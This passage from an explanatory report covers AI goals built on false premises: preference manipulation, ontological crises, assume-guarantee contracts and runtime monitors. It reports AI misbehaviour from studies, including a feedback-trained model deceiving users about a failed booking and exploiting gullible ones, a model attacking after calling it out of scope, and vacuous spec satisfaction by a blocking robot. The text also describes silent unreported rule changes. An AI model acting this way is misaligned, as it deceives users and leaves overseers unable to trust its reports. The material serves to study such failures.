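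In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this and would score the first occasion at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later occasion at +100. If the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, the total from influencing him is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. For any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy under this objective is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on accumulated clicks have roughly this objective.

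A system that serves only Bob's initial preferences can trap him in them, even though this design seems safer because the system gains nothing by changing them. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one, and will convert him back if he recovers. Retraining it on his current preferences may not help, because by then he will ask for more of the same. A system can even push someone away from the preferences it serves. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that maximises his initial preferences persuades him to become a poet and keeps him one, even though he later rates each step at −10.

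A shorter horizon doesn't reliably remove the incentive either. It would protect Bob, because the horizon would end before the conversion produced a net gain in reward. But clickbait earns reward immediately and loses the user's trust later, so only a system with a longer horizon has a reason to avoid it.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found a weakness in each.

| Whose judgement counts | Weakness |
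|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Permits any influence that the person ends up approving |
| The person at the start | Can lock preferences in, or lead to a life the person hates |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still reward influence |
| The person at each moment, if the system leaves the development of preferences unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
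| The person at this moment, ignoring the future | Still rewards clickbait |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and it can still reward influence away from itself |
| Every possible version of the person, each of whom must do at least as well as without the system | May permit only inaction when the versions disagree |

Bob's case looks like a plain failure partly because of the story attached to the numbers. The same numbers would also fit a piano teacher whose pupil hates the first lesson and loves all the others. Carroll and colleagues accept this, and conclude that the formal structure sometimes can't determine which influence is legitimate. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other in acceptable ways without a general theory of changing preferences.

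In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users to test whether it would learn to manipulate or deceive them. Within a few rounds, the model told users that a failed booking had succeeded, and it left out the drawbacks of harmful choices they were considering, which made them more likely to go ahead. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in gullible users and treat the others properly, even when only 2% of users were gullible.

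In most of these cases, the system games the feedback without changing the user's preferences. The advice about harmful choices is closest to Bob's case, but Williams and colleagues concede that its set-up was unrealistic, because users who made the harmful choice then had a good experience. Another language model played the users, and the trained model is small and old. The findings about attempted repairs will probably be more lasting. Mixing safety data into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

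A system can also hold people's values back without any incentive to do so. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a user with values V, an assistant with a picture M of those values, and a society in which the best-adapted values, E, keep drifting:

dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

Here w is how fast the user adapts to society, λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture, and α is how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards that picture. If E drifts steadily, the user ends up (α + λ)/(λw) steps behind. At the paper's default settings (α = λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 for a user without an assistant. Raising α to 0.4 increases the lag to 100 steps.

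The user has little chance of noticing, because the assistant is always 1/λ = 10 steps behind the user, whatever α is. In the model, people stop using an assistant only when it no longer matches their values. At the default rate of drift, they would keep using it 99.8% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Faster updating reduces the user's lag, which falls to 24 steps with λ at 0.5 and α back at 0.1.

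The result depends on how the model represents an assistant's influence. In the model, an assistant can only pull a user's values towards a record of the past, so a stronger pull necessarily increases the lag. An assistant that told people how the world had changed would reduce the lag, but the equations have no term for this. The model also counts keeping up with society as success, though Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting society can be morally necessary. *Constructive Alignment (2026)* responds to the wider problem by proposing that developers measure how a system affects people's preferences over time and decide which forms of influence to allow, instead of matching current preferences.

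### When a word no longer refers to anything clear

A household asks its AI shopping assistant to buy a sofa. The assistant places the order, the father pays, and his daughter sleeps on the sofa. When a leg breaks, the assistant writes to the shop, whose refund agent has the goal of satisfying "the customer". That goal was designed for a world in which one person ordered, paid, used the goods and complained. The agent may have every fact about this order and still be unable to determine whose satisfaction its goal refers to.

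The general version of this problem is an ontological crisis. An agent predicts outcomes using a model of the world, and its utility function assigns a value to each state in that model. If the agent switches to a better model, the new model may not contain the states that the utility function refers to. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. When it learns quantum mechanics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer has an obvious meaning.

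De Blanc rejects defining the goal over what the agent's sensors report. This could avoid the crisis, since the set of possible reports doesn't change, but designers care about the world itself, and an agent with such a goal might manipulate the signal. He instead proposes that the agent translate its goal by looking for a map φ from each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it maps to, weighted by probability.

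To find φ, the agent also needs a map back, written φ⁻¹ although it may not be an exact inverse. For each action, let T₀ and T₁ be the tables of transition probabilities in the old and new models, and let A₀ and A₁ be the tables of what the sensors would show in each state. The agent then looks for maps that make these approximations as close as possible:

T₁ ≈ φ⁻¹T₀φ, T₀ ≈ φT₁φ⁻¹, A₁ ≈ A₀φ, A₀ ≈ A₁φ⁻¹

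The first one means that if the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates that result back, it should get the same answer as it would from the new model. The agent measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and minimises the total.

de Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. It believes there are four squares, wants to stand on the rightmost one, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that there are five squares. The best result from ten runs of a simple search matched each new end to the old end and split the new middle square about evenly between the two old middle squares. The right end keeps its value of 1 and every other square gets 0, as most people would expect.

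The answer is less satisfying if the designer had wanted the agent on the third of the four squares. The same φ gives a value of 1 to the fourth of the five squares and about 0.5 to the third, so the agent will stand one step from the right end. That is right if the designer wanted it near the right-hand door, but wrong if she wanted it on the third square from the left, under a lamp. Both descriptions fit the same square in the old corridor, and the structure of the models gives no reason to prefer either.

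de Blanc presents the method as a first attempt. It covers only models with finitely many states and unchanged sensors and actions, it takes too much computation for large models, and the search can settle on a poor map.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) describes an agent that starts without a model of the world, so its designer can't assign values to states in advance. Instead, the designer writes a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", and the agent looks for something in its learned model that matches. Hibbard wanted to stop agents from deceiving themselves. Ring and Orseau had argued that an agent with a goal defined over its observations would choose to use a "delusion box", a device that replaces its observations with ideal ones.

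In Hibbard's first example, the world has three on-off variables. The agent can see two of them and earns a point whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite its own observations. The variables follow a regular pattern that has a 1% chance of breaking at each step, so an agent that overwrote its observations would guess worse and worse. The agent therefore prefers to keep observing the world. Hibbard proves this for the example but not for agents in general, and notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing by observing.

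The approach removes one premise but adds another, because its specification here, "the variable that isn't observed", works only if the learned model has exactly one such variable. Hibbard acknowledges that specifications are prior assumptions about the environment, and that an agent may fail, or have to keep searching, if nothing matches. He expects human designers to make valid assumptions about the physical world. That expectation is reasonable for John Smith but less so for "the customer", which matches three things in the family with the sofa. An agent that keeps learning may also have to match its specifications again whenever its model changes, which would bring back the problem of translation.

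Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, studied what happens to a goal when a new model of the world replaces an old one, a transition he calls model splintering. A goal splinters when a more detailed model allows several reasonable versions of it that agreed in every old case but disagree in a new one. *"Generalised" models* lists examples from physics, where successive theories replaced natural motions with forces and forces with curved space-time. It also gives the example of a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. When Yugoslavia broke up, loyalties that had been compatible came into conflict, and such a person had to decide which of them had mattered.

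The proposed response is for an agent to become cautious, or ask, when its goal splinters. This resembles Inverse Reward Design, except that the agent is unsure what the features are rather than how much each one matters. The agent needs only a way to handle the next change, not a perfect model of the world in advance. In the sofa example, it could ask the shop whether to pay the cardholder or the household, without defining "customer" for every possible economy.

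Some version of a goal will always fit the past cases but give a different answer on a new one. For example, "Refund every customer except the one who writes next Tuesday" fits all the shop's past orders. The definition of splintering therefore counts only natural versions, and somebody has to define "natural". Splintering may also be hard to detect, because most neural networks have no explicit list of concepts and no moment at which one model replaces another.

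### Whether a more capable system would repair the goal

A capable language model has learned what refunds are for. It may recognize that a 30-day limit from purchase makes no sense for a sofa that takes six weeks to arrive, and it could infer that the shop would want to help the girl with the broken sofa. If models get better at this, stale goals might matter less.

There is some evidence for this. Yang and colleagues found that models often met requirements their prompts left out, and GPT-5.6-luna wrote useful tests from a release note. But progress hasn't been steady, as GPT-5.1 did much worse than GPT-5 on the simulated iPhone tasks.

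Understanding the designer's intention also isn't enough if training has rewarded something else. In the replay of the AISI incident, Claude Mythos 5 said when asked that an attack was harmful and out of scope, but attacked anyway. Williams and colleagues' model became good at reading people and used this skill to find the ones it could exploit. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, suggests in an interview summarised in The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug* that current models mostly seek reward or a grader's approval rather than secretly pursuing long-term plans. If he is right, a more capable model will mainly get better at inferring what the grader will reward. This helps the shop only as far as its grader reflects the current facts, and a grader that counts closed tickets doesn't reflect them.

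The outcome therefore probably depends more on how developers train a model than on how capable it is. A model that learned to follow the purpose of its instructions can use its greater ability to notice that a rule is outdated. But if its developers keep training it on the outdated reward, the same ability helps it find the policy that exploits the false premise.

Sometimes there is also no single intention to infer. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to forget that and order a burger. The assistant may fully understand both requests and still not know which one to obey. And when the shop's engineers wrote the refund rule, they had no opinion about AI shopping assistants.

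A successful repair can cause trouble later if it goes unreported. Suppose the refund agent counts the 30 days from delivery, although its prompt specifies the date of purchase, and doesn't tell anyone. Customers are happy, and the engineers go on believing that the rule works. When they switch to a model that follows the prompt literally, it will start refusing refunds on sofas that arrive late, and the engineers will probably blame the new model.

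## Writing premises down and checking them during operation

Engineers who write a premise down can check it against the world while the agent works, instead of relying on the agent to tell them when the premise fails. Formal methods, the part of computer science that proves facts about systems mathematically, has a standard way to write a premise down, called an assume-guarantee specification. It requires a system to achieve a guarantee, G, provided that its environment satisfies an assumption, A. A has much the same role as K in the formula from requirements engineering. Researchers call the pair a contract, although nothing forces the environment to satisfy A.

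### A robot that blocks its own corridor

Suppose a hospital tells a delivery robot to be on time if the corridor is clear. The usual logical reading is "if the corridor is clear, then the robot is on time", which is false only when the corridor is clear and the robot is late.

| Corridor | Deliveries | "If A then G" | Acceptable to the hospital? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | On time | Satisfied | Yes |
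| Clear | Late | Violated | No |
| Blocked | On time | Satisfied | Yes |
| Blocked | Late | Satisfied | Only if the robot didn't cause the blockage |

The robot can therefore park across the corridor and deliver nothing. This makes A false, so the robot satisfies its specification vacuously, without achieving G. If training rewards satisfying the specification, parking may well be the best policy, because it always works and uses hardly any power.

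Requiring both A and G doesn't solve the problem, because a porter can leave a bed in the corridor and no robot can guarantee A. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) instead requires that the system can't trivially make the assumption false. "Nobody except the robot blocks the corridor" comes closer to meeting this condition than "the corridor is clear", though a very slow robot could still make it false by causing a queue of trolleys.

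The flaw affects reactive synthesis, in which software constructs a controller automatically from a logical specification. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare it to a football coach who promises a win provided that none of his players gets injured. He can keep the promise by injuring one of them himself. They propose four goals for a system that relies on assumptions:

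- **Be correct:** achieve the guarantee whenever the assumption holds.
- **Don't be lazy:** do as well as possible when it doesn't.
- **Never give up:** keep trying when success is possible but not certain.
- **Cooperate:** let the environment satisfy the assumption, and help it if possible.

"If A then G" meets only the first goal, and none of the alternatives that Bloem and colleagues reviewed met all four.

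*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) studies cooperation. In its example, two robots share a six-cell maze, and each has to keep visiting two corners. One robot's specification assumes that the other will keep reaching its own corners. An existing synthesis tool produced a robot that moved into one of the other robot's corners and stayed there forever.

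Their algorithm adds a condition called non-conflictingness, which requires that the other robot always still have some way to reach its goals. The synthesised robot now waits for the other to pass, and both keep visiting their corners. Computing time still grows at the same rate with the size of the problem. But the condition protects only assumptions that something will keep happening. A log of one run also can't show whether the condition held, because it concerns what the other robot could still have done.

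### Contracts for learned agents

*ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for estimating how often learned systems meet their contracts, still uses the simple implication, so it counts a run as a success whenever A is false. A robot that always blocked the corridor would score 100%, so anyone who uses this measure should also report how often A held.

If several agents share an environment, each agent's guarantee can serve as an assumption for the others. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this approach. For example, two delivery robots could each guarantee to keep the corridor clear, and a robot that parked across it would break its guarantee.

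*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies contracts to language-model agents that use tools. In one example, the contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and requires the agent to keep refunds within the authorised limit. The paper's monitor, ContrAgent, reports a failed assumption separately from a broken guarantee. Either one leads to a block while the agent is running, so an agent gains nothing by making the assumption false. Assumptions can refer only to things the environment determines, such as tool results and permissions, although an agent may influence those indirectly.

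In simulated customer-service tasks, ContrAgent raised the share of forbidden requests that the agent refused from 32% to 98%. The agent still completed 90% of permitted requests, compared with 91% without the monitor. With the rules in the prompt instead, the agent refused 94% of forbidden requests but completed only 64% of permitted ones. These figures measure how well the agent followed known procedures, not how well the monitor detected false premises.

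A single exception can also void a strict contract. If a bed blocks the corridor for one minute, "if A then G" does not require the robot to meet G at any point that day. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper, proposes that a small violation of an assumption should weaken the guarantee by at most a proportional amount. It concedes that language-model agents still lack automatic methods for working out how far to relax an assumption.

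### A record for each premise

Few premises about customers or couriers are easy to express in formal logic. A more practical option is a short record that lists the premise, its source, a review date, an observable sign that the premise no longer holds, and the action to take if that sign appears. The table gives two records for the refund agent.

| Field | Reopened tickets | Payment unit |
|---|---|---|
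| Fact | More than 57% of customers with an unsolved problem reopen their ticket within seven days | issue_refund reads amounts in euros, not cents |
| Source | Customer survey before launch | The payment code and a test refund |
| Review | Every three months, and after any change to the website | Before each release of the payment tool |
| Sign of failure | A survey estimate below 70%, or too few replies to make one | The payment company reports a different sum from the one the agent promised, or reports nothing |
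| Action | The support manager stops retraining on live tickets and has the reward revised | The payment system blocks further refunds, and the engineer on duty corrects the wrong ones |

The sign uses 70%, above the 57% threshold given earlier for the best policy, to leave time to act. If the share falls by a tenth of its value each year, the shop has almost two years to change the reward before the share reaches 57%.

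The survey also needs that margin because its estimate is imprecise. Only 5% of customers have an unsolved problem after careful service, so the shop would need replies from about 2,000 customers to find 100 with an unsolved problem. Even then, the estimate could be off by about 9 percentage points. The payment check takes much less work because a program can compare every sum, but it detects an error only after the first wrong payment. The test refund before each release is meant to prevent that payment.

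Each record also needs a person responsible for it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a paper on commitments by AI agents, asks who takes responsibility for a deployment's assumptions and what happens if they fail. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) recommends attaching assumptions to the claims and evidence they support, so that people can tell what to recheck after a change. It aims to cover critical assumptions rather than every background belief, and the same limit would keep the shop's list manageable.

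### Signposts

Military planners have used similar records for decades. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe a method that the research organisation RAND developed for the US Army. It has five steps:

1. Identify the important assumptions behind a plan, meaning those whose failure would require significant changes to it.
2. Work out which of them could fail within the period the plan covers.
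3. Define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly indicate a change in an assumption's vulnerability.
4. Define shaping actions, which try to prevent an assumption from failing or to bring the failure about.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it fails.

A later book, Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning*, uses the term "load-bearing" for assumptions that matter in this way.

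The main difference from the shop's records is that a signpost can appear while the assumption is still true. Dewar and colleagues give the example of Shell, which was considering an expensive platform in the Troll gas field on the assumption that gas prices would hold. European countries had informally agreed to limit the Soviet share of their oil and gas markets to 35%, but if relations improved, cheap Soviet gas could lower prices. Shell's planners therefore listed politicians and economists who might lead a Soviet reform. Mikhail Gorbachev was on the list, and in 1985 he brought one of the listed economists to Moscow as his chief adviser. A company that watched only the price of gas might not have learned of the change until after it had built the platform.

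For the refund agent, a signpost would be a courier announcing a trial of pickup points. The shop could respond with a shaping action, such as a contract that requires the courier to report when customers collect their parcels. It could also hedge by writing and testing a rule for pickup points before it needs one.

Dewar and colleagues require a signpost to be unambiguous and genuine, and they consider ambiguity the harder problem. For example, several UN interventions wouldn't clearly show that the United Nations had replaced the United States as the world's policeman. With AI agents, genuineness may be the harder problem, because an agent that can edit the records a monitor uses can hide a failure. The payment check therefore uses the payment company's figures, which the refund agent can't change.

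### What to do when a premise fails

The best response depends on how many cases the false premise affects and how much harm a delay does.

| Response | Example | When it is worse than carrying on |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Block every refund | Most decisions are still right, and inaction does more harm than the errors |
| Ask a person | Send pickup-point claims to a clerk | The clerk can't answer in time or sees the same misleading data |
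| Fall back to a cautious policy | Refuse doubtful claims | The policy relies on the same false premise or does more harm than the errors |
| Reinterpret the goal | Count the 30 days from collection | The system misjudges what the designer wanted |

If the payment tool reads every amount in the wrong unit, the shop should stop. But suppose pickup points lead to 2 wrong refusals in every 100 claims. Stopping would prevent those 2 errors but delay all 100 claims, so it would be worthwhile only if a wrong refusal did at least as much harm as 50 delays. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system designed for up to 100 planes at once. If one more plane arrives, software that has to meet its guarantees only while that assumption holds may stop serving all the planes, although making the extra plane wait would be far safer.

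Stopping can do harm even in less dramatic cases. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), an agent got 144 tasks right on its own but only 41 with a monitor that made it abstain when it seemed to have made an error. The monitor intervened on 186 tasks, but the agent alone got only 100 of them wrong. Intervening on the same number of tasks at random would have caught about 130 errors. This monitor looked for execution errors, but one that looks for false premises can also stop an agent that would have succeeded.

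An agent that stops also needs to know why, or it may try again. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) blocked actions that had become unsafe while four small language models were planning them. The models retried 48.2% of the blocked actions when they were told only that the data had changed and given a possibly outdated copy, but 1.6% when they were told which condition had failed and its current value. The refund agent should therefore receive the failed premise from the record, not just an error code.

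A human fallback works only if the person has enough time and better information than the agent. Bloem and colleagues describe a method for cars and aircraft that must warn the operator in advance and avoid calling on them unnecessarily. A clerk who sees only the courier's delivery date can't correct the refund agent's mistake about pickup points, even with plenty of time. A cautious policy can have the same weakness. If the agent falls back to refusing every claim after day 30, it still uses the delivery date that caused the problem.

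Reinterpreting the goal keeps the system useful but gives it the most freedom. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this with explicit rules. A shield, software that overrides an agent's forbidden actions, works from written assumptions and guarantees. When a checker detects a violated assumption, it pauses the agent. Repair software then weakens the assumption to fit what happened, and weakens the guarantees only if no controller could otherwise satisfy them.

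In one test, an agent controls a pump in a mine. It must pump after the water gets high but must not pump after it detects methane, which could explode. The original rules were based on the assumption that high water and methane never occur together. When they did, a fixed shield that enforced both rules failed in every evaluation. The adaptive shield, which changed the pumping rule to apply only when there was no methane, always succeeded.

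That success is partly a matter of definition, because the researchers measured it against the repaired rules. Dropping the methane rule would also have removed the contradiction, but could have caused an explosion in the mine. Somebody still has to decide which rule to relax or drop. But people can read the repaired rules and object to them, which they couldn't do with the refund agent's silent correction.

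In the pump example, a formal check also exposed a premise before deployment. Georgescu and colleagues added the goal that high water must always clear eventually, and the check showed that no controller could guarantee this, since methane might never clear. They had to assume that the mine would keep having periods without methane, each long enough to pump.

In the arcade game Seaquest, the researchers made a submarine use oxygen faster than the rules assumed. The adaptive shield kept the submarine safe and scored 59 on average. Two cautious training methods without a shield also kept it safe, but scored only 20 and 22. A shield that had the correct oxygen model from the start scored 76, which was 17 points more than the adaptive shield, which had to discover the false premise during operation.

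### False alarms

Ten independent monitors that each raise a false alarm on 1% of days will raise at least one on 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% of days, or about 35 days a year. With 50 monitors, the figure is 39.5%. If each of ten premises fails about once in 1,000 days, the shop will get about ten false alarms for every real one, and staff will probably start to ignore the alarms.

Reducing each monitor's false-alarm rate to 0.1% brings the combined rate for ten monitors down to 1.0%, but a stricter threshold usually detects real failures later. In the ticket survey, if 75% of dissatisfied customers still reopened their tickets, about one survey in ten would fall below the 70% threshold by chance. A 60% threshold would almost eliminate these false alarms but leave much less time between an alarm and the point where the best policy changes.

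It also matters whether a monitor checks the premise itself or reacts to any change. Zheng and colleagues compared the two in a test database with 16 kinds of operation, such as approving a data snapshot for use. While an agent was preparing to act, another program changed the data. Some changes were harmless, such as an audit note, while others made the action unsafe, such as a failed validation. A monitor that reacted to any change in the relevant record blocked the action in 80% of the harmless cases, and one that reacted to any change in the system's data blocked it in all of them. A monitor that checked the stated conditions blocked no actions in the harmless cases but still stopped every action that violated one of those conditions.

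But nobody builds a monitor for a premise they haven't listed. The researchers added five hazards that the stated conditions didn't cover, including an expired approval. The precise guard missed all five, while the guards that reacted to any change stopped three. The shop could therefore use both kinds, with a precise check to block payments and a broader one to prompt a review of the records.

### Checks that agents write for themselves

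The engineers could also leave the monitoring to an AI agent. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, tested this in five settings. Agents wrote programs to do a task, improved them over several rounds and, in some versions, wrote checks on the assumptions behind their rules. The programs then ran alone while the researchers changed facts about the environment. A program counted as failing if it lost more than half its normal performance.

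The table gives results for programs written by OpenAI's Codex. The outcome rule raises an alarm when the number of successes falls below half its usual level. The general monitor learns what normal runs look like and reacts when a run differs from them.

| Setting | Failures | Missed by the program's own checks | Missed by the outcome rule | Missed by the general monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% |
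| Kangaroo, another arcade game | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% |
| Managing server capacity | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% |
| AppWorld, compiling reports from apps | 28 | 89% | Not available | 61% |
| Craftax, a survival game | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% |

The general monitor caught many failures but also raised alarms in 40% to 100% of the changed environments where programs still worked. These percentages may not hold in other settings, because the counts are small outside Seaquest and five changes caused 187 of the 295 Seaquest failures.

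A check can miss a failure if the event that triggers it stops happening. In Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers, and a program checked that reaching a diver increased the number on board by one. When the researchers made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached another diver, so the check never ran and raised no alarm, although rescues fell to zero. Likewise, a monitor that checks how the refund agent handles reopened tickets would raise no alarm if customers stopped reopening them. Both of the shop's records therefore treat missing evidence as a sign of failure.

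The agents could usually fix problems that their checks had missed. When the researchers called Codex back without telling it what had changed, it repaired 69 of 77 undetected failures in Seaquest and all 92 in server management and AppWorld. In simulated ten-day Seaquest deployments with a failure, programs kept 35% of their normal value if nobody called the agent, 46% if the programs' own checks triggered the call, and 81% if the general monitor triggered it. If the programs had still relied on their own checks, perfect repairs would have raised the 46% by only about one percentage point.

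Telling Codex that only a failed check would call it back reduced the share of failures its new programs missed from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. Three open models given the same explanation in AppWorld still missed between 84% and 100%. Asking Codex for broad coverage instead of giving it this explanation produced monitors that missed no failures but raised alarms in 99.8% of Seaquest episodes where nothing had changed.

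In Seaquest, the better programs checked that rescues kept happening. The refund agent can't do the same because it doesn't see whether a customer's problem is solved. Its situation is closer to AppWorld, where programs couldn't tell whether their reports were correct. Codex's improved checks compared answers from independent sources. Similarly, the shop could compare the courier's delivery date with the day the customer says she collected her parcel.
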